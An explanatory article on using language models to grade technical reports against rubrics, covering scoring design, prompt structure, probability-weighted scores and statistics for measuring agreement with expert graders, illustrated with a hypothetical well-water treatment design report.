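# Grading technical documents with language models: rubrics, calibration to expert graders, and criteria drift

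## Rubrics, point scales and worked examples

Teachers, reviewers and funders routinely grade technical documents such as lab reports, design reports, research proposals and papers. In recent years, some have handed part of this work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They give the model a document, a written scoring guide and often a few documents that people have already marked. The model returns scores, usually with a sentence or two of explanation. A model used this way is an LLM grader, and it is usually tested by comparing its scores with human marks, the scores that expert graders gave the same documents.

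### What a rubric contains

A rubric is a scoring guide that McTighe and Arter (2000), in *Glossary of Assessment Terms*, define as a fixed scale, such as one of four points, with a list of criteria that describe the work at each score point. A criterion is one quality that the grader judges, such as whether a report justifies its method. A level descriptor is a sentence or two stating what a document must show to earn a given score on that criterion. McTighe and Arter call a list of things to look for, without descriptors, a performance list. Two graders using such a list can agree that the method matters and still disagree about whether a report deserves a 3 or a 4. A descriptor such as "good justification" hardly helps them, because it only restates the score in words.

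Many rubrics also come with worked examples, which are documents or parts of documents shown with their scores and usually the reasons for them. In writing assessment, these are traditionally called anchor papers. They help because words like "adequate" and "most" have no fixed meaning until a grader has seen a case. The system in *CoGrader* (2025) grades student project reports, then rescores each one by comparing it with benchmark reports that an instructor has marked. Instructors who tried it rated the reliability of the first-pass scores 4.91 on average and that of the rescored ones 6.08, though these ratings measure the instructors' confidence and not the accuracy of the scores.

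*An LLM-Powered Assessment Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) For Higher Education* (Vatankhah Barenji, Salimi and Khoshgoftar, 2026) includes a rubric from a first-year engineering course. It has five criteria, each with four levels from "Needs Improvement" (0–49%) to "Excellent" (80–100%). On the criterion for design approach, an excellent report presents a logical, well-structured process and justifies all its design choices. A good one justifies most of them. A satisfactory one lacks either a clear structure or justification for key decisions. Because the criterion combines structure and justification, a grader has to decide without guidance how to score a report that gives excellent reasons in a muddled order.

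Scoring each criterion separately, as this rubric requires, is analytic scoring. Holistic scoring gives the whole document one overall score. An analytic rubric needs a rule for combining the separate scores, most often a weighted sum. Vatankhah Barenji and colleagues work through a report that earns 90% for problem definition, 60% for engineering principles, 75% for design approach, 45% for reflection and 90% for communication:

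0.20 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.15 × 45 + 0.15 × 90 = 72

A total of 72% lies in the "Good" band, although the report was good on only one criterion out of five. A holistic grader might have reached the same total or might have given the report a low mark because its engineering principles were weak. Holistic scoring is quicker and leaves room for that kind of judgment, but it does not show how each criterion contributed to the mark. Analytic scoring does, but a strong impression on one criterion tends to influence the scores on the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Coffman and Kurfman (1966), in *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading*, compared the two methods by having four readers mark an American history examination question once with a single score and once with three.

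Designers of LLM graders have taken the separation further. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe atomic rubrics, which break quality down into statements that are either true or false of the document. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software that sends each criterion to the model in a separate request, partly to limit the halo effect. One of their tests, on research answers written by AI systems, used 931 yes-or-no criteria for 65 questions, about 14 per question. Yes-or-no criteria work well for checking whether a fact is present. They work less well for justification, because a report can partly justify its method. A five-point scale can record that, but it needs good descriptors.

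### From essay readers to language models

Rubrics and anchor papers became standard because expert readers disagree badly without them. In a classic study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 distinguished readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, to grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The study did not try to control how readers used its nine-grade scale. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation between their grades and 0 would mean none. More than half of the variation in grades came from chance or from the private preferences of single readers.

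Testing organisations could not accept that, given their volumes. In December 1963 about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay for the College Board, the American admissions-testing body, and 145 readers marked the essays in the following week (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964, *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963*). That is some 550 essays per reader, even if each essay was read only once. Training readers became the common remedy. ASCD's *A Guide to Standardized Writing Assessment* describes the usual procedure, in which readers study a scoring guide that defines each score point and then review papers that exemplify it.

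Computer grading began at almost the same time, when Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguishes "trins", the intrinsic qualities that a human judge cares about, from "proxes", the countable features used to approximate them. For example, the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for apt word choice, which is a trin. Page's program counted 30 proxes in each of 272 high-school essays, including commas, spelling errors and prepositions. A regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' grades. Variation in word length (0.53) and average word length (0.51) had the strongest correlations with those grades.

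To test the weights, Page fitted them on half of the essays and used them to grade the other 138. Page then printed a table of correlations among five judges, one of them the computer, and invited readers to guess which. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer's did not stand out. But the program ignored word order, and Page left open how to handle subject-matter content in essay questions on history, philosophy or science, a problem that also applies to technical documents.

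Commercial essay-scoring systems, which came into use in the late 1990s, still worked by collecting essays that people had marked, measuring features of the text, and fitting a formula that reproduced the marks. Page's program received only counts and grades, never a rubric, whereas an LLM grader receives the criteria and descriptors as text and can produce a score without any marked examples. Chen and colleagues trace this practice to work from 2023 such as MT-Bench, in which a model judged chatbot replies as a whole, and G-Eval, which scored generated text on separate dimensions. Neither dealt with engineering reports or research papers, and those who applied the method to technical documents met new difficulties.

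### What makes technical documents hard to grade

Unlike a school essay, which can argue persuasively for almost anything, a design report has to be correct. Judging correctness takes knowledge of the subject, and more advanced work requires more of it. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) makes this point about graduate students' reports on research papers. The grader must know the field well enough to check the student's account of the paper and then to judge the student's criticism of it. A rubric can list correctness as a criterion, but it rarely contains the knowledge needed to assess it.

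Technical documents are also long, and the sentence that decides a score may be far from the claim it supports or undermines. A model's grading accuracy seems to depend at least as much on what it has to find and connect in the text as on the text's length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong models as judges of long, mostly machine-written texts from six datasets. On three datasets, accuracy generally fell as the texts grew longer. On another, all four models did best on texts somewhat below the middle of the length range.

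Much of the evidence in a technical document is in graphs, equations, data files and cited sources rather than prose, and some of it never reaches the model. *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics* (2026) describes a system that automatically extracted the text of lab reports and ran character recognition on the embedded images. Some of the resulting evaluations were invalid, especially on rubric items that involved mathematical notation or graphs, and the scores could not replace the instructors'. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that grading was most reliable on structured criteria with clear evidence in the report. The models sometimes failed to use the context of the assignment even when the prompt included it.

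Good prose can also hide bad work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of scientific writing by sentence length and syllables per word across three large preprint archives. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers that showed signs of a model's help. The study is observational and infers model use from the wording of abstracts, but the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference. Long words were among the best predictors in Page's program, and on this evidence, a grader that still relies on them will misjudge a growing share of the documents it grades.

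Planting flaws in a paper shows most clearly how far polish can carry it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 checkable errors into 55 conference submissions. One kind of edit changed a "2.25×" speed-up in the abstract to "2.5×" but left the results section unchanged. Two models reviewed the papers and caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check numbers and figures. Their scores hardly separated good papers from bad ones. Working from the text alone, they gave every group of unaltered papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, while human reviewers had averaged 3.4 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. Both models were open-weight systems well behind the best of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current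 models. Human reviewers are not a reliable standard either. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which experts missed major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers.

### A design report as an example

In a hypothetical example, an engineering team writes a design report on removing iron from a small village's well water. One criterion in the rubric is "justifies the chosen method", scored from 1 to 5. This criterion covers only justification, unlike the design-approach criterion in the engineering course.

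| Score | Level descriptor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The report names a method but gives no reason for choosing it, or gives only reasons that have no bearing on the task. |
| 3 | The report gives relevant reasons for the method and mentions an alternative, but compares them only in general terms, with little evidence from the project's own data or requirements. |
| 5 | The report compares the method with realistic alternatives against the project's stated requirements, supports the comparison with calculations, test data or cited sources, and states the conditions under which the method would fail. |

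Scores of 2 and 4 are for reports that fall between two descriptors. The rubric comes with one worked example, an extract that an experienced water engineer scored 3:

> The well water contains 4 mg/L of dissolved iron and our target is 0.3 mg/L. We chose aeration followed by sand filtration. Aeration needs no chemicals, so it is cheaper to run than chlorine dosing, and it is an established way of removing iron.

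The engineer's reason reads: "I scored this 3. Low running cost and avoiding chemicals are relevant reasons, and the report mentions chlorine dosing as an alternative. But it gives no cost figures and doesn't show that aeration will work on this water. Aeration turns dissolved iron into particles that the sand can catch, but this happens slowly in acidic water, and the report doesn't give the pH."

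The extract is fluent and contains nothing false, but it omits the pH. A grader who knows no water chemistry won't notice the omission and could easily award a 4.

If an LLM grader also gives this extract a 3, that is only one match, and whether the grader agrees with experts depends on its scores over many documents. Describing agreement also takes several statistics, because a grader can rank documents much as experts do but give them different scores. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 ranked 56 student projects much as the teaching assistants did, with a correlation of 0.74, but its totals were on average 41 points lower on a 100-point scale.

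Good agreement on the documents used to adjust a grader's prompt doesn't show that the grader will work on new ones. Its designer may have adjusted the prompt until it graded twenty marked water-treatment reports correctly, adding a rule about pH that is useless for a report on a footbridge. A grader is overfitted if it closely matches the marks on the documents used to adjust it but does worse on new ones.

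Criteria drift is a change in people's grading criteria caused by grading itself. After forty reports, the water engineer may come to feel that a team that omits the pH has not justified aeration at all, and may start giving such reports a 2, even though the descriptors have not changed. An LLM grader that still gives them a 3 then matches a standard the engineer no longer holds.

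## How a language model turns a rubric into a score

An LLM grader is usually a small program that calls a language model. The program builds a request, sends it to the model, reads a score from the reply, and repeats this until every criterion has a score. The designer makes choices at each step, and some of them change the scores.

### One grading run

Suppose the document is the design report on removing iron from well water, and the criterion is "justifies the chosen method". The request begins with general instructions to grade from the evidence in the document. It then gives the assignment, the criterion, its level descriptors, any worked examples and the report. The program also adds a reference solution if there is one. Design tasks rarely have one, but a short note that aeration works slowly in acidic water would help the model detect that the report doesn't give the water's pH.

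Designers also write instructions to counter tendencies they have seen in models. For example, the default prompts in Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software include instructions to judge each criterion separately from the submission's overall quality, and not to pick a middle option out of uncertainty.

The request also sets the order of the reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the score comes first, the explanation can only defend it. If the model first quotes evidence and then gives a reason, the score can depend on both. A good reply about the well-water extract might read:

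> Evidence: "Aeration needs no chemicals, so it is cheaper to run than chlorine dosing." Reason: The report names an alternative and gives a relevant advantage, but it has no cost figures and no data on this water. Score: 3.

Autorubric's prompts instead ask for the verdict first and then one or two sentences of explanation. The order matters less with models that reason before they reply. In either order, the explanation may not describe what produced the score, and Rao and Callison-Burch call such explanations rationalisations after the fact. A quotation from the report is easier to check than an explanation, because a program can search the report for it.

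Other tools use different procedures. According to *RubriX* (2026), a model using G-Eval first expands the criterion into a list of evaluation steps, then fills in a form with the score. In Ragas, another evaluation tool, the model picks the score whose description fits best and adds written feedback.

The program then extracts the score from the reply, which is easiest if the request specifies a fixed format. Even then, some replies are empty or unreadable. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, asked each of three language models for 5,003 judgments on single criteria. Nine requests to one model failed, and the software recorded three of these as "not met". A reader of the results would have mistaken a network fault for a fault in the answer. It is safer to record a failed request as missing and send it again.

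### One criterion per request, or the whole rubric

Designers who send each criterion separately mostly want to avoid the halo effect. The same comparison of judges tested whether separate requests help, using three lower-priced models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of material that people had already scored. The material was chemistry exam answers, essays by language learners, chatbot replies and dialogues, none of which resembled a technical report in length or content.

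In most of the 27 pairings of a model with a set, the two methods matched the human scores about equally often. Only two differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both were on the learner essays, where giving the model the whole rubric at once produced more matches, by 5.9 percentage points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. Even then, Luna gave the raters' exact level only about a fifth of the time.

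Individual scores moved much more than the averages. The two methods gave different verdicts on 24.3% of the judgments for Luna, 11.6% for Gemini and 22.6% for DeepSeek. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical whole-rubric requests for a tenth of the material, 13.8% of the verdicts changed for Luna, 7.4% for Gemini and 12.1% for DeepSeek. The rest comes from the change of method, or from changes to the models in the eight days between the runs. A designer who switches methods halfway through a batch of reports could change many students' marks while the average accuracy stays the same.

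For technical documents, the best evidence favours giving the model the whole rubric at once over giving it one criterion at a time. For *Exposía*, Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) collected research proposals by computer science students, which instructors had scored on 36 criteria covering matters such as motivation, methodology and schedule. Seven models scored 55 drafts on 31 of these criteria, with either one criterion or all 31 in each prompt. The researchers grouped the drafts by the instructors' median score on each criterion and compared the spread of the models' and instructors' scores within each group. The combined prompt brought the models closer to the instructors and was cheaper.

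One possible reason is that criteria often depend on each other. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests of Autorubric, a chemistry question had one criterion for fully explaining a relationship and another for partially explaining it. The teaching assistants appear to have treated these as alternatives. The software sent each criterion to Gemini 3 Flash separately, and on the "partial" criterion the model agreed with the teaching assistants on only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where they had not. A full explanation contains a partial one, and a model given only the "partial" criterion cannot take into account that the answer has already earned credit under the other.

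Judging each criterion in a separate request adds less cost than the number of requests suggests. In the comparison of judges, this approach took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, because a model has to write out its judgment of every criterion either way. The cost ratio would be higher for long reports, since each request sends the whole document again. Providers charge less for text at the start of a request if a recent request started with the same text, so putting the report before the criterion can make separate requests less expensive. The software in this comparison put the criterion first, and Luna's provider almost always charged full price for the document.

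### Scale points and yes-or-no checks

The range of a rubric's scale has a modest effect on how closely a model's scores agree with people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average, which would be 1 if the two sets of scores were identical, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

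This is weak support for a five-point scale. The models were older ones with reasoning turned off, and they judged items such as summaries, chatbot answers and pairs of sentences. On the chatbot answers, the 0–10 scale did best. Every scale allowed fractions, so the 0–5 scale was not really coarser than the others. The study does show that a model's scores on one scale cannot simply be converted to another. Li and colleagues compared each model with itself across the three scales and found an average agreement of 0.95 for judging whether text was toxic, but only 0.74 for judging chatbot answers.

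In practice, a technical rubric can have only as many levels as someone can describe. Few engineers could describe what separates a 71 from a 74 on a criterion such as justification. Each added descriptor also lengthens every request to the model.

Yes-or-no checks avoid the problem of describing levels. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) requires each check to test one thing, be objectively true or false, and contain the information needed to verify it. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" fails the last requirement, while "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" passes. For the water report, a designer might replace the justification criterion with checks such as "gives the pH of the well water" and "compares the running costs of at least two methods in figures". The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a 2025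 study in which criteria written for a particular question worked far better than generic ones. However, somebody has to write new checks for every assignment.

Yes-or-no checks are also easier to get exactly right than graded criteria, partly because each has only one wrong answer. In a test of Autorubric on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the only yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, it matched the label exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time. Being one level off on a criterion may matter little in a report graded on ten criteria, but a wrong yes-or-no verdict gives or removes all the credit for that check.

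The order of the options can also matter, because some models are more likely to pick an option because of its position. Autorubric therefore shuffles the options and attaches a fixed value to each one. When Rao and Callison-Burch turned shuffling off in the same set of conversations, exact accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 4.6 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each setting only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

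### Reasoning, abstaining and repeating

Many current models can reason at length before they reply, and users can set how much. In the comparison of judges, going from default to high effort changed each model's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, while costs rose by about 25% for Luna and 108% for Gemini. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't run the models without reasoning, so the result only applies to adding reasoning beyond the default. The texts were also short, and checking a chain of calculations in a design report could easily need more reasoning than judging a chatbot reply.

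A grader can also let the model abstain. If a report's graphs or equations never reached the model, a forced score would be a guess. But models rarely use this option. In the main runs of the comparison, each model abstained on 12 to 29 of the 5,003 judgments. The instructions told them to abstain rarely, and the texts were mostly complete, so the rate might be higher for lab reports with missing figures. A more reliable safeguard is to have the program check that every figure and table has loaded before it sends the report.

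Running the grader several times shows how stable its scores are, and stability differs greatly between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Averaging the runs removes some of this random variation, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as overlooking the missing pH.

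Using several models helps with that only if they make different mistakes. In the comparison of judges, the median score of the three language models did not significantly beat the most accurate single judge on any set. On all seven sets with graded criteria, the models agreed more with each other than with the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They picked out 84 graded judgments that Jev got wrong with high confidence, and the median of the three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

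A panel of models can also be less accurate than its best member. On the artificial chatbot conversations, a majority vote of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone. Using several runs or models is probably more useful for finding reports where the scores disagree, which a person can then read.

### Probability-weighted scores

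A single whole-number score doesn't show how close the model was to choosing a different score. Rao and Callison-Burch note that models asked directly for a score tend to give many documents the same one, such as 3 out of 5, even when the prompt asks for decimals. A probability-weighted score can distinguish between these documents.

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the next token is the score, these probabilities show how strongly the model leaned towards each one. Suppose that for one report it gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 3, 0.4 to a score of 4 and 0.1 to a score of 5. The weighted score multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results:

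0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.6

The most likely single answer is 3. A second report for which the model gives 3 a probability of 0.95 and 2 a probability of 0.05 would also get a 3. Its weighted score is 2.95, which places it below the first report instead of tied with it.

Some providers return these probabilities with the reply. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five open models compared two answers and replied with a single letter, and the probabilities of the two letters showed how strongly each model preferred one answer. If the provider doesn't return them, a designer can run the grader many times and average the scores. For example, twenty runs that produce ten 3s, eight 4s and two 5s also average 3.6.

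The evidence that weighting improves agreement with human graders is mixed and comes from decision models. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the most probable level with the weighted score rounded to the nearest level. For Jev, the rounded score matched the human level significantly more often on four of the seven graded sets and was never significantly worse. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, it was significantly better on two sets and significantly worse on two others. Rounding loses much of the benefit of weighting, since 3.6 becomes 4, and the test did not measure whether unrounded scores rank documents better.

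Weighting has other weaknesses. A model that has already reasoned its way to a 3 may give that score a probability close to 1, so weighting barely changes the score. A report that gets a 1 or a 5 with equal probability has a weighted score of 3, the same as one that is clearly average. Weighting also pulls scores away from both ends of the scale, because a report can get a 5 only if the model gives every lower score a probability of zero. This can add to central tendency, a grader's habit of giving too many middle scores.

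### Combining the criteria

Once each criterion has a score, the program combines them. Autorubric first converts every level to a value between 0 and 1. It then takes a weighted sum, as in the engineering course's rubric, and divides it by the sum of the positive weights:

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / W₊

Here v is a criterion's value, w is its weight, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights only. Criteria with negative weights act as penalties. They describe an error and have the value 1 if the document contains it. Suppose the water report gets these results on a five-point scale, with the levels spaced evenly from 0 to 1:

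| Criterion | Result | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations are correct | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Justifies the chosen method | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| States the project's requirements | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conclusion contradicts the report's own data | Present | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The total is 3.25, and the positive weights add up to 6, so the score is 3.25/6 = 0.54. Without the penalty it would be 0.71. The contradiction lowers the score as much as failing to state any requirements would, and the designer should check that an engineer would agree with that weighting. Results below 0 count as 0, so two bad reports can get the same score even if one has far more errors. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls as the grader finds errors.

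When the model abstains on a criterion because it cannot assess it, Autorubric by default leaves the criterion out and removes its weight from the denominator. If the comparison of methods in the water report were in a table that failed to load, and the model abstained on justification, the score would be 2.25/4 = 0.56, slightly higher than the report got with a readable but mediocre justification. If the designer instead counted an abstention as zero, the score would be 2.25/6 = 0.38, and the team would lose marks for a technical fault. It makes more sense to send such a report to a person.

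The model must also read penalty criteria carefully, because "met" here means that the report contains the error. Autorubric's prompt explains this at some length. A model that misunderstood this would penalise reports for errors they had avoided.

### Whether the model follows the criterion

All of this assumes that the model judges the document against the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* by reversing the criterion and leaving everything else unchanged. They sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and used replies by two small models, Gemma and Llama. A third model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the rewritten pairs by hand. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict, but this happened in only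 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's replies and 32.2% of those with Llama's.

The failures were very one-sided. For 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs, the judge marked the reply as violating both the original criterion and its reversal. It seems to have marked almost every criterion as violated. But some of these verdicts may have been correct. If one criterion requires a reply to recommend an ambulance and its reversal requires advising against one, a reply that never mentions ambulances fails both. The result depends heavily on how many pairs were like this, and a check by eye could easily miss them.

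A companion test avoids that difficulty by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the reply. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one reply meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it. The judge assessed both replies correctly in 37.7% of cases and both incorrectly in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each reply would give 25% for each outcome, so the judge did better than chance but still very poorly. Some of the replies may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

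The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 with about seven billion parameters. It is far weaker than the 2026 models in the comparison of judges, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. Better models do appear to use the wording of the criterion. On one chemistry question in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash, given five marked examples, agreed with the teaching assistants on 91.6% of 203 decisions. A model that ignored the wording could hardly have done that, because the question had seven criteria and the share of students who met each one ranged from 15% to 69%. But none of those criteria was reversed, and a model that follows ordinary wording can still misread a negation.

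Models can also read a rubric too literally. Jev's makers warn that it may do this with negations and the scope of a criterion. The language models in the comparison had instructions to watch for both, yet they repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest literal reading as one possible cause, along with conventions that the human raters knew but the criteria did not state.

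Even a criterion that looks simple leaves room for interpretation. One of the student proposals described broad goals for cancer research without stating a research question. The criterion that asks for a research question is worth up to 2 points, and the two instructors gave the proposal 1 and 0. Zyska and colleagues report that GPT 5.2 gave the proposal 0 because it found no explicit question, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 1. Llama 3.3 gave it 2 and described the question as clearly formulated.

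A designer can test a grader for such failures before trusting it. For example, the designer can take a report the grader has already scored, delete the sentence comparing aeration with chlorine dosing, and have the grader score it again. The score for justification should fall below 3 because the report no longer mentions an alternative, while the score for correct calculations should stay the same.

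## Measuring agreement between two sets of scores

A grader can pass that kind of test and still give scores that experts would reject. To find out, its designer needs a batch of documents that experts have already marked. Suppose the water engineer and two LLM graders score the same ten design reports on "justifies the chosen method", from 1 to 5:

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
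|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Grader A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reports that studies of essay scoring by language models most often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Graders A and B each have a QWK of about 0.75 with the engineer, but the engineer gives the top score to two reports, while A gives it to none and B gives it to four.

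### Matches and distances

Exact agreement is the share of documents that get the same score from both graders. It is 50% for A and 20% for B. A 2 in place of a 5 lowers it no more than a 4 in place of a 5 does. Exact agreement also depends on how often each score occurs, which is why *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) treats it as less reliable than QWK. If an engineer gives a 3 to eight out of ten reports, a program that always prints "3" has 80% exact agreement with the engineer.

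Adjacent agreement counts two scores as a match if they differ by at most one point. Here it is 100% for both graders, so it does not distinguish between them.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between the two scores. A is one point off on five reports and B on eight, so their MAEs are 0.5 and 0.8. MAE ignores the direction of the errors, which signed error, the average of LLM score minus human mark, includes. B never scores below the engineer, so its signed error is +0.8. A scores three weak reports too high and two strong ones too low, so its signed error is only +0.1. A signed error near zero can therefore come from an accurate grader or from one whose large errors cancel out.

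### Correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It equals their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. A's scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the engineer's, and B's have a correlation of 0.96.

B is the better grader by this statistic, although it gets only two reports exactly right. As *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square* (2019) points out, the correlation ignores both bias and scale. B's correlation would still be 0.96 if all its scores were a point lower, or if it scored out of 100 instead of 5. In the same way, Claude Opus 5.5 could rank the data science projects much as the teaching assistants did and still score them far lower. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations ignore even more,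 because they use only the order of the documents. The order is enough to choose the ten best proposals out of fifty, but not to decide which reports pass.

### Correcting for chance

Two graders who hand out scores at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes that part of the agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is exact agreement, and pₑ is the exact agreement expected if each grader kept its own mix of scores but assigned them to documents at random. The engineer gives a 3 to 30% of the reports and A gives it to 50%, so by chance both would give a 3 to 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the reports. Adding 2% for the 2s and 8% for the 4s makes pₑ 25%, so A's kappa is (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.33. For B, pₑ is 22% and kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Like exact agreement, ordinary kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad, so it does not reflect the fact that B never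 places a report above one that the engineer preferred.

QWK weights each disagreement by its square, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. Textbooks define it by comparing a table of observed pairs of scores with a table of the pairs to expect by chance. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derive an equivalent form that needs no tables. In terms of means and variances, it is:

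QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (variance of human marks + variance of LLM scores + squared difference of means)

The variances are population variances, which divide by the number of documents and not by one less. The denominator is the mean squared difference that would result from pairing human marks with LLM scores at random. The engineer's marks have a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 1.56. A's scores have a mean of 3.3 and a variance of 0.41, and B's have a mean of 4.0 and a variance of 1.00. So:

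QWK for A = 1 − 0.50 / (1.56 + 0.41 + 0.01) = 0.75

QWK for B = 1 − 0.80 / (1.56 + 1.00 + 0.64) = 0.75

B makes larger errors, but the denominator in its QWK is also larger, partly because B's leniency increases the difference between the means. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and negative values are possible. For continuous measurements, statisticians call the same formula the concordance correlation coefficient.

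Squaring the differences assumes that all steps on the scale are equal. Vaughn and Justice note that the step from 1 to 2 on an essay scale may not equal the step from 4 to 5. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of argumentative essays, adds that a fixed quadratic penalty may not match what a rubric's levels mean. In the water rubric, QWK gives the same weight to the step up from 1, which a report earns by giving any relevant reason, and the step from 4 to 5, which may require stating when the method would fail.

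The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation between documents by the total variation, which includes the disagreement between graders. It has several versions. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between graders and is 0.75 for A and 0.94 for B. The absolute-agreement version includes that difference and is 0.77 for both. If a paper reports an "ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether leniency lowered it.

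Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The expected disagreement is based on all the scores pooled together, regardless of grader, so alpha works with any number of graders and with missing scores. When disagreement is measured by squared differences, alpha is 0.76 for A and 0.74 for B. Because of the pooling, alpha cannot show which grader was lenient. QWK and the ICC cannot show this either, because they stay the same if the human marks and the LLM scores are swapped.

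### The same coefficient with different faults

| Statistic | Grader A | Grader B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 20% | Size and direction of errors |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% | All one-point errors |
| MAE | 0.5 | 0.8 | Direction of errors |
| Signed error | +0.1 | +0.8 | Errors that cancel out |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.93 | 0.96 | Differences in level and spread |
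| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | −0.03 | Size and direction of errors |
| QWK | 0.75 | 0.75 | Direction and source of errors |
| ICC, consistency | 0.75 | 0.94 | A constant difference in level |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.77 | Direction and source of errors |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 | 0.74 | Direction and source of errors |

The mean squared difference in the QWK formula splits into three parts, and these show where each grader goes wrong:

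mean squared difference = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)² + 2 × (product of standard deviations) × (1 − correlation)

For A, this is 0.01 + 0.37 + 0.12 = 0.50. Most of the error comes from spread, because A compresses a five-point scale into the scores 2, 3 and 4. For B, it is 0.64 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.80, and most of the error comes from leniency.

The two faults need different corrections. Subtracting one point from every B score would produce eight exact matches out of ten and raise its QWK to 0.92, though a correction chosen on these ten reports will look better on them than on new ones. Subtracting 0.1 from every A score would leave its QWK at 0.75. A's scores need to be spread over a wider range, but A gave a 4 to all four of the best reports, so no formula applied to its scores can separate the two that deserved a 5 from the other two. The model would have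 to supply that information, for example through probability-weighted scores or a clearer descriptor for the top level.

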